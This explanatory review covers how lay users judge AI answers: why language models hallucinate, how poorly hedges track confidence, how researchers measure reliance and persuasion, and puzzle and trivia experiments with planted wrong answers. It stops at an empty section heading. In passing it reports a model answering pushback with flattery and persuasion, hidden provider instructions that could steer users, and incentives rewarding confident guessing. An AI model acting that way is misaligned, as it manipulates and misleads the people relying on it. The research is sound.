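# How well lay users judge the reliability of AI answers and resist AI persuasion

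## What does it take to judge an AI answer, and who has to do it?

An AI assistant is a conversational program built on a large language model. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these programs about rashes, mortgages and city council candidates, and within seconds they get a few paragraphs of clear prose. Most of the people asking are lay users, who have no expertise in AI or in the subject of their question but still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

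That decision can involve either of two tasks. Often the assistant's makers meant it to help but the answer is wrong, and the user has to spot an unintended error. At other times somebody has instructed or trained the assistant to change what the user believes, buys or votes for, and the user has to resist. Checking facts may not help the user resist, since a persuasive answer can consist entirely of true statements. Researchers mostly study the two tasks separately, but in both the user often cannot check the content. Someone who asks whether a rash is dangerous, for example, does not already know the answer. The user then has to judge the source, and an assistant gives a stranger little to go on. It has no professional licence to show, and its manner is much the same on topics it handles well and topics it handles badly.

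### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it to behave like a useful conversation partner, partly by having people rate its answers.

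*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes two further inputs to an answer. Every conversation begins with instructions from the provider, normally hidden from the user, about what kinds of answer the model should give or avoid. A company could use these instructions to tell its assistant to steer people. Many assistants also retrieve web pages that match the question, add them to the model's input and generate the answer from them. Retrieval helps, but the answer is still generated text and can cite a source that does not exist.

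Engineers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, because a program that produced only valid statements would in effect have sorted valid from invalid already. So they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

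error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the sorting test − two correction terms.

The corrections are small in cases like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Nobody can do well on the sorting test for birthdays, because no pattern links a name to a date. The errors follow even if every sentence in the training text is true. One consequence is a rule of thumb for rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

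Kalai and colleagues reject "autocomplete" as the explanation for these errors, because their result covers any model fitted to the distribution of language, and people also say one word at a time. Their proof doesn't show that a finished product must make errors, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood.

Incentives in testing and training help explain why AI assistants don't admit ignorance more often. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Developers who tune their models to such tests are therefore training them to guess. Kalai and colleagues make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their work published in *Nature*.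 The human raters used in post-training add to this incentive because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters also prefer answers that agree with them.

### Why the wording seldom gives an error away

When a person says "I think the clinic shuts at five" rather than "The clinic shuts at five," the listener is more likely to phone first. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether readers can use a model's hedges in the same way. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to express any uncertainty in words. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted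 it. A model passed if it used words like "perhaps" consistently, even if it didn't use them to mean what a human would.

The models mostly did not use hedges consistently. Within one kind of task, a given phrase went with a fairly stable level of confidence, but that level changed when the task did. Average confidence also differed little from one hedge to another, even though confidence in individual sentences ranged from none to complete. For most models, the ranking of phrases by confidence held up across tasks largely because it included "no hedge at all", and it weakened when that entry was removed. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but not much from which hedge it chose. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the ones people use now.

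*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a cruder measure for newer models. It collected wrong answers from 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, and used one of those models, Claude Fable 5.2, to label them. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, so most wrong answers came without any warning. Even the 39% is hard to interpret, because nobody labelled the right answers. If a model hedges every answer, its hedging doesn't help readers tell which ones are wrong.

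Information about whether an AI answer is correct seems to exist, but not much of it reaches the answer's wording. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites earlier work in which larger models estimated fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were correct.

Asking the assistant whether it is sure can make matters worse, because it may defend a mistake persuasively. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed back on answers they believed were wrong, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery.

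### Six terms and one tax return

Suppose Ruth is filling in her first tax return and asks an assistant twenty questions about it. Sixteen of the answers are right and four are wrong.

*Trust* is Ruth's attitude toward the assistant, the belief that it will help her. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what she does, which here is copying fifteen of the twenty answers onto the form. Three of those fifteen are wrong, and adopting wrong advice is *over-reliance*. She also rejects four answers that were right, out of five she throws out, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*.

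*Discernment* is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Ruth accepted twelve of the sixteen right answers and three of the four wrong ones. Both rates are 75%, so she has no discernment. *Calibration* is the match between how reliable she thinks the answers are and how often they are right. If Ruth guesses that sixteen of the twenty answers were right, her calibration over the whole set is perfect.

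So a person can know exactly how often an assistant errs without knowing which answers are wrong. A warning that AI makes mistakes may improve their estimate of the error rate without helping them find the errors. Ruth's caution kept one error off the form, but it also kept off four correct entries. Unless she had a better source for those five questions, she might have done better to copy everything, though that depends on the stakes, since one wrong line on a tax return can do more harm than four blank ones.

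The six terms apply less well to persuasion, because many political and moral opinions can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers studying persuasion compare people who talked with a persuasive assistant to people who did not, and call the difference in attitude or behaviour the persuasion effect.

Researchers have long studied both of Ruth's mistakes in people's use of machines. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) called relying too heavily on automation "misuse" and neglecting automation that works "disuse." Later experiments seemed to disagree about which mistake people tend to make. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to stake money on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019)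 found that people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. The results probably differ because participants in the first study had seen the model make errors, while those in the second generally had not seen the algorithm make any. In both studies the machine provided little more than an estimate. An AI assistant also gives reasons and responds to what users say, so these older results apply to it only loosely.

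### Who has to judge

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half use AI chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. Finding information is the most common use, reported by roughly four in ten adults, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Smaller groups ask for medical advice or for diet and fitness information. Thirteen per cent get news from chatbots, and one in ten use them for emotional support.

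About a third of U.S. adults used AI chatbots in 2024, though Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* notes a change in the wording of the question. Use varies widely by age, and Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* reports that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over.

More people have to judge AI answers than use chatbots. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another tenth are unsure whether they have. Since 51% do not use chatbots at all, at least one adult in ten must be reading these summaries without using a chatbot. These readers did not seek out an AI answer and may not think of the summary as one.

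Most users are at least somewhat confident in their ability to use chatbots. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 18% of adults are extremely or very confident, 22% are somewhat confident and 8% have little or no confidence. Over a third of users are therefore highly confident. But the question was about using chatbots, and a person can be good at getting answers from one and poor at telling which of them are true.

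### How often assistants are wrong now

No single error rate exists, because it depends on what people ask. Two tests from late 2026 mark out the range.

*Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the scores do not describe everyday use. The models also had no web search or other tools. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each question belongs to a family of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on the stricter measure, though refusals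 accounted for a few points of the drop.

For someone judging a model as a source, the pattern of its failures matters more than the rate. Failure on one question in a family only weakly predicted failure on the others. Most often, a model got a single variant wrong and the other three right every time. A correct answer to nearly the same question is therefore weaker evidence than it feels. The user's own sense of difficulty is also misleading. Across question types, models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.64). People had trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did worst on tasks like counting objects, which people find easy. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is hard to notice without doing the task oneself.

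The other test concerns factual knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which has since removed those that had become too easy. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and admissions of not knowing.

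When models don't give the correct answer, they differ widely in how often they give a wrong one instead of declining to answer fully. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which is about one wrong answer in twenty questions. A model that answered as many correctly but had a rate of 59% would be wrong on about one question in four. Caution also has a drawback, since Argon answered only 48% of the questions correctly and gave no full answer to most of the others.

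A lay user sees none of these figures in the chat window, and they change with new releases. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall in the rate from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so users who have learned how much to doubt one model may misjudge the next. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that fewer hallucinations did not reassure him, because the systems are "plausibility engines" and the errors that get through are the convincing ones.

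## How do researchers measure whether people rely on AI well?

Ruth copied fifteen of the assistant's twenty answers onto her tax return, but she may have already known ten of them. To measure how much the assistant influenced her, a researcher has to know what she thought before she saw its answers.

### Answering twice

Researchers usually use a design from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then makes the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers applied this judge-advisor design to AI. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes the first answer.

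In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design with 200 people from an online panel, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw a simple text classifier's verdict, and could then revise their own verdict and confidence rating. They earned 12 cents for every correct decision but got no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

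The design also works outside the laboratory. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used it in live trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, looked at suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer that counted for points.

The alternative is to show the advice together with the question. This is closer to ordinary use, since few people write down their own answer before asking an assistant. But without a first answer to compare with, researchers need a second group that gets no advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain the calculation in *Beyond AI advice*. Suppose 40% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI on a question, but only 10% of the advised group do. The advice removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. This figure describes the group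 as a whole, so researchers can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

Answering first may also change how people treat the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first came closer to following the algorithm as often as they should, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow. Results from the judge-advisor design may therefore not apply exactly to people who read the assistant's answer before thinking about the question.

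The standard method is to have participants answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people rely on AI, and 20 of them used this method.

### Why trust questionnaires aren't enough

Asking people how much they trust the AI would be much easier. Schemmer and colleagues also did this, using a seven-point scale and items such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy."

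Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI well. People don't always act on their trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that the adviser's suggestion is the best option available. A customer who trusts the adviser may also reject a particular suggestion. Ratings also reflect people's misperceptions of how reliable a system is, and someone may rate an assistant highly because it tends to agree with them. More fundamentally, a rating covers the system as a whole, whereas good reliance depends on which individual answers a person accepts.

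The link between trust ratings and behaviour is only moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so (a correlation of 0.425). People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to have lower scores, so a low rating may come from a careful user. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw explanations with the advice switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for people who didn't, but the two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical (4.40 and 4.45).

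### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Karl answers 200 questions with two options each, sees an AI's answer to every one, and answers again.

| Before the advice | Questions | What Karl does next | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl and the AI are both right | 100 | Keeps his answer | 100 |
| Only the AI is right | 60 | Switches on 45 | 45 |
| Only Karl is right | 25 | Holds firm on 10 | 10 |
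| Neither is right | 15 | Keeps his answer | 0 |

Karl gets 125 questions right alone, or 62.5%, and 155 with the AI's help, or 77.5%. The AI alone gets 160, so Karl would have scored 80% by accepting all its answers. He scored lower because he refused to switch to the AI's answer 25 times and was right on only 10 of those questions. With two options, refusing to switch raises his score only if he is right more than half the time when he does so.

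The simplest measures count how much he relied. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives two of them:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers = 175/200 = 87.5%

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it = 60/85 = 71%

When the answer is a number rather than a choice, researchers use the weight of advice, as Logg, Minson and Moore did in *Algorithm Appreciation*:

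weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If Karl guesses that a town has 40,000 people, the AI answers 60,000 and he settles on 55,000, he has moved 15,000 out of a possible 20,000, so the weight is 0.75. None of these three measures depends on whether the advice was good. Karl could have had the same switch fraction by switching on all 25 questions where the AI was wrong and only 35 where it was right.

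The next step is to count right and wrong advice separately:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers in the final set ÷ all wrong AI answers = 30/40 = 75%

under-reliance rate = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers = 15/160 = 9%

But Karl had already chosen 15 of those 30 wrong answers before he saw the AI's. When a person and an AI agree from the start, it is impossible to tell which of them the person relied on, so Schemmer and colleagues leave those questions out. They use only the disagreements in which one side was right:

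relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ questions only the AI had right = 45/60 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ questions only the person had right = 10/25 = 0.40

A perfect user would score 1 on both ratios. But the ratios exclude questions on which Karl and the AI agree from the start, including 15 on which the AI confirms his mistake and he keeps his wrong answer. Such confirmation can lead people to reject correct advice. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that teams that started with a wrong answer usually adopted a correct AI suggestion, but their under-reliance rate rose to 64.5% when one of their two AI teammates had repeated their mistake.

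Studies calculate over-reliance with different denominators, so anyone comparing them has to check which one was used. The same behaviour by Karl counts as 75% over-reliance if the base is all wrong AI answers, and 60% if it is only the questions where he was right at first. Raees and Papangelis list a third version, which divides the number of right answers he abandoned by the number of times he and the AI disagreed, giving 18%. Of the 22 studies in their review, ten used the first approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two sorted outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

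Zero is also not always the right target for over-reliance, because a user can score above zero without making any bad decisions. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) considers a user who knows exactly how reliable an AI is and for whom accepting its answers unchecked is the best choice. If 80% of those answers are right, 10% are partly right and 10% are wrong, and a partly right answer counts as half an error, this user's measured over-reliance is 0.15.

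### Separating discernment from willingness

People who rarely change their minds will have high relative self-reliance whether or not they can recognise bad advice. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations mostly stuck to their first answer, switching to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. The quality of the advice made almost no difference to them, although Schemmer and colleagues took their relative self-reliance of 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong.

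Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint blip on a screen, separates the two things. Call the share of right advice a person accepts H, for hits, and the share of wrong advice F, for false alarms. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

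c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is sensitivity, which measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, which measures willingness to accept advice. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to refuse it.

Over all 200 questions, Karl ends up with 145 of the AI's 160 right answers and 30 of its 40 wrong ones. That makes H 0.91 and F 0.75, so d′ is about 0.64 and c is about −1. Berger and colleagues count only disagreements. By their method, Karl's H is 0.75 and his F is 0.60, and d′ falls to about 0.42. The d′ for all questions is higher because it includes the questions where he and the AI agree. He keeps all of those answers, and 87% of them are right, so this d′ also reflects his own knowledge of the subject. The d′ for disagreements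 comes closer to measuring how well he judges advice that conflicts with his own view.

By the same formula, d′ was about 0.04 for people in the hotel-review experiment who saw no explanations and about 0.23 for those who did. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people took conflicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.6. So Karl is no better than these people at telling good advice from bad, but he is much more willing to take advice.

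More sensitivity is always better, but the best criterion depends on the situation. People should accept more of an AI's answers when it is usually right, and fewer when a single error would be a disaster. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

The same paper describes a problem with short tests. If a test contains four wrong answers and a person accepts all four, F is 1 and z(F) is infinite. The standard fix is to add 0.5 to the number of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the total number of wrong answers, which turns 4/4 into 4.5/5, or 0.9. With so few wrong answers, one lucky guess can change a person's d′ a lot, so it takes several tests to get a stable estimate.

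A combined score for "appropriate reliance" can rise just because people follow the AI more, provided the AI is usually right, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

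### How much better could Karl have done?

Karl scored lower than the AI, which suggests he should have followed it more. But he gave the AI's wrong answer 30 times and rejected its right answer only 15 times, which suggests he should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues noticed the same contradiction in published studies and resolved it by comparing a person's score with the scores of ideal decision-makers.

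They start with a baseline, the score from always following the better of the two sources. For Karl, that means always following the AI, which scores 80%. They then set a benchmark, the score of someone who sees both answers and always makes the best possible choice between them. This person would get every question that either Karl or the AI got right, which is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. Karl scored 77.5%, 15 points below the benchmark.

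To divide up the 15 points, Guo and colleagues imagine someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as Karl does, in 60 of the 85 disagreements, but picks the best 60. The gap between the benchmark and this person is the reliance loss, the cost of relying too much or too little. The gap between this person and Karl is the discrimination loss, the cost of relying on the wrong occasions. The AI happened to be right in exactly 60 of the disagreements, so the imaginary person also scores 92.5%. Karl's reliance loss is therefore zero, and all 15 points are discrimination loss. He took the AI's side the right number of times and chose the wrong questions to do it on. (Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 12.5 points, so that they can compare experiments.)

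The benchmark assumes that every question contains some clue to which answer is right, so Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound and also calculate a lower one by grouping similar questions together. If the questions contained no clues, it would be best to side with the AI in every disagreement, and Karl's 25 refusals would count as under-reliance. (The next section discusses whether following the AI can be the rational choice.) Karl does seem to have picked up on some clues, since he finished with 155 right answers, and a person who switched on 60 of the 85 disagreements at random could expect about 150.

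Separating how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change the explanation for poor results. Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law-school admission test along with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve their scores, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI too often but lost very little by it. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix. In another experiment they reanalysed, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little over copying it, so the results could hardly have shown good judgment.

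Researchers therefore need at least four numbers to judge how well someone like Karl relies on AI: how often he accepts right advice, how often he accepts wrong advice, his score without the AI, and the AI's score alone.

### What people believe about an answer

Some experiments ask for a belief instead of a decision. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The usual measure of calibration for such data is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

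expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose Karl is 90% confident in 100 of the AI's answers, of which 85 are right, and 70% confident in the other 100, of which 75 are right. Both gaps are 5 points, so his calibration error is 0.05. If he had said "80%" every time, his error would have been zero, but like Ruth he would have shown no discernment. For this reason, Steyvers and colleagues separately assess how well people's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

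A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ratings score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1. Karl, with his two levels of confidence, scores 0.58. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts language models' own confidence signals at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Even with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% in a simulation meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

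The choice of questions affects calibration results too. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant who expected the models to be as accurate as in everyday use would have looked overconfident. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that their classifier, which was 86% accurate overall, was right on exactly half of them, and they gave participants no accuracy figure. Researchers need many wrong answers to measure reliance, but participants who see errors unusually often will probably seem more gullible than they are outside the lab.

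All these formulas also assume that an answer is either right or wrong. An AI assistant may write six paragraphs with one bad sentence, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for such partly wrong answers.

### Measuring persuasion

Researchers who study persuasion measure how far opinions move. In another invented example, a thousand people rate their support for a bus subsidy from 0 to 100. Half, chosen at random, then talk with an AI that argues for the subsidy, and the other half talk with an AI about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the subsidy again. Support rises from 50 to 58 in the first group and from 50 to 53 in the second.

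persuasion effect = change in the persuaded group − change in the control group = 8 − 3 = 5 points

Without the control group, researchers would have reported 8 points, 3 of which have nothing to do with the AI's arguments. Perhaps buses were in the news that day, or being asked about the subsidy once made people think more about it.

Before-and-after change is especially misleading when researchers pick people for their extreme views. Suppose they invite only people who rated the subsidy above 80. Some hold that view firmly, but others were in a good mood or clicked carelessly, and those people will probably give a lower rating next time whatever anyone tells them. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, an AI that argued against the subsidy would seem to have persuaded them. A control group picked in the same way would drop by about the same amount, so subtracting its change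 from the AI group's change removes the effect.

A control group doesn't remove every distortion. People who have just heard an AI argue for the subsidy may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly, while people who talked about cooking get no such hint. The choice of control group also determines what the measured effect means. Researchers measure the effect of the whole conversation if the control group chats about cooking, but only what conversation adds to the arguments if the control group reads the same arguments in a leaflet.

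Random assignment already makes the groups comparable, so the first rating is mainly useful for making the estimated effect more precise. People differ widely in their support for bus subsidies, and those differences add noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the standard error of the effect is about 1.6 points. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the first reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points.

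Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of people's scores. If the SD is 25 points, a 5-point effect is 0.20 SD. Some researchers divide by the SD of the changes in people's scores instead, which is much smaller because most people's views hardly change. In this example it would be about 11 points, making the same effect 0.45 SD. When the outcome is a yes-or-no action, such as signing a petition, the effect is a difference in percentage points. The persuasion rate adjusts this difference for people who would have said yes anyway.

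An average effect of 5 points can occur because everyone moved by 5 points, or because one person in ten moved by 50 points and the rest did not move.

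## How often do people accept AI answers that are wrong?

An assistant's natural mistakes are too scattered for a controlled comparison, so experimenters secretly instruct a model to give wrong answers or ask it about things it reliably gets wrong. Errors are far more frequent in these experiments than in ordinary use, and much of the dispute over the experiments is about how much that difference matters.

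### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In three studies with 1,372 participants in all, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave people seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others. Both kinds of answer came with a short explanation.

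In the first study, 121 people in a university laboratory worked without the assistant and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 had access to it and consulted it on just over half. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. This difference gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but it made little difference because they followed most of the bad advice too.

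However, the 79.8% figure overstates the harm. Many people make the planted error without help, and nobody recorded participants' answers before they saw the advice. The drop in accuracy, about 14 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of the harm caused by the bad advice.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show which answers people gave, but provide less evidence of how closely people scrutinised the AI's answers first. Someone who read the explanation carefully and was convinced looks the same in the results as someone who copied the last line.

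Access to the assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not measurably less confident.

The second study gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it didn't make people consult the assistant more often. Those who consulted it under the limit followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time and right advice 67.4% of the time, so they didn't favor the right advice. Without the limit, people were not much better, following wrong advice 74.6% of the time and right advice 80.3% of the time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the limit had changed how selective people were. For regular users, the assistant's accuracy mattered much more than the time limit. Under the limit,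 they solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third study, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). By the formula in the previous section, d′ was about 1.2 with pay and feedback and about 0.3 without, so the first group was better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Still, people in that group who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it more often than not. Because the same group got both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which of them helped. People seldom get such feedback outside a laboratory (a later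 section discusses what they learn from it).

Across the three studies, people one standard deviation above average in trust in AI had about four times the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it, compared with people of average trust. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test had less than half the odds, as did people who said they enjoyed hard thinking. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have raised their trust ratings, just as trust may have led them to rely on it.

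### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they don't know. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the web rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

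The five experiments had 3,132 participants. In the first, people could send each question to the live model, and in the next three they could request one of its stored answers. In the last, the answer appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results. In the later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

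| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 cents won or lost | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 10 cents won or lost | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer appears unasked) | None | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (AI answer appears unasked) | 10 cents won or lost | 39% | 7% |

When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right (9.2% compared with 27.5%). In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

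Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would restore "I don't know" answers mainly among people without AI, but it had a small effect on both groups. In the two experiments where people chose whether to ask the AI, payment made them ask a little less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3). It also raised the accuracy of people with AI from 7–11% to 14–17%, but they would still have done better without the assistant. In Experiment 3, paid participants with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

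The disappearance of "I don't know" is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it looks. In the unpaid groups, a wrong answer had no penalty, so anyone with a possible answer might as well give it. With 10 cents to win or lose, people could expect to gain by answering whenever their chance of being right was above 50%, and someone who had found assistants mostly reliable could easily believe the chance was that high. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one and frequently got the others right.

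The 18-point fall in accuracy is harder to excuse, because people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right in favour of the assistant's wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers to questions they would have left blank couldn't have reduced the number of correct answers.

### An assistant that starts to give false answers

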